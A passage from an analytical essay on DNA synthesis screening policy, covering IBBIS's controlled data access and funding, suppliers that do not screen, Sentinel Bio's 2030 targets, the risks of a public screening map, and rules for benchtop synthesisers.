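IBBIS controls the data through a contract with the people who owned them and a journal's willingness to publish on those terms, so it needed no treaty or vote. That made the arrangement quick, but it leaves a private committee to decide which scientists count as legitimate. In its account, Microsoft mentions no appeal for those the committee rejects. The funding is also slightly awkward, because a scientist who suspects that Microsoft overstated the improvements has to apply to a programme that Microsoft paid for. The endowment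 helps, since IBBIS does not have to please the company every year to keep the money. Publishing the number of applications and refusals by country would help more.

### Suppliers, machines and money outside the system

The confidential warning could only help companies that already used screening software. A supplier that doesn't screen had no software to fix, and it may even gain customers when its competitors become stricter. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. The Common Mechanism removes most of the software cost, but a small company still has to pay someone to review the orders it flags.

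Zakaria and colleagues recommend that companies that do no screening start with simple checks: a comparison with a recognised list, a verified institutional email address, and a named person who handles suspicious orders. They worry that small suppliers will give up if governments present the most advanced methods as the entry requirement. Starting with simple checks is sensible for these companies, though such checks would do little against a patient attacker. Zakaria's co-authors include people from IBBIS and SecureDNA, who have an interest in more companies taking up screening because both organisations provide screening tools.

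*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the grant-maker Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Both targets look very ambitious, since only 69 of more than 700 suppliers can be identified as screening, and 36 of the 38 suppliers in the influenza test failed it. Sentinel Bio also does not want attackers to be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public map of screening is in tension with that goal. IBBIS can use the map to put pressure on companies by showing who screens, but the more complete it becomes, the more it would help an attacker find a company that doesn't.

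Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier can screen the order. The American policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The European proposal would also require machines to have screening functions. Neither would add screening to machines already in laboratories. Gronvall notes that the American policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to.

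IBBIS also has no guaranteed income for most of its work. Microsoft's endowment pays for controlled access to the data from one study, not for updating the Common Mechanism or keeping the map current. No state is required to fund the foundation. Screening software needs constant maintenance as AI design tools improve, and a supplier in a poor country that relies on the free version would have few alternatives if donors stopped funding it.
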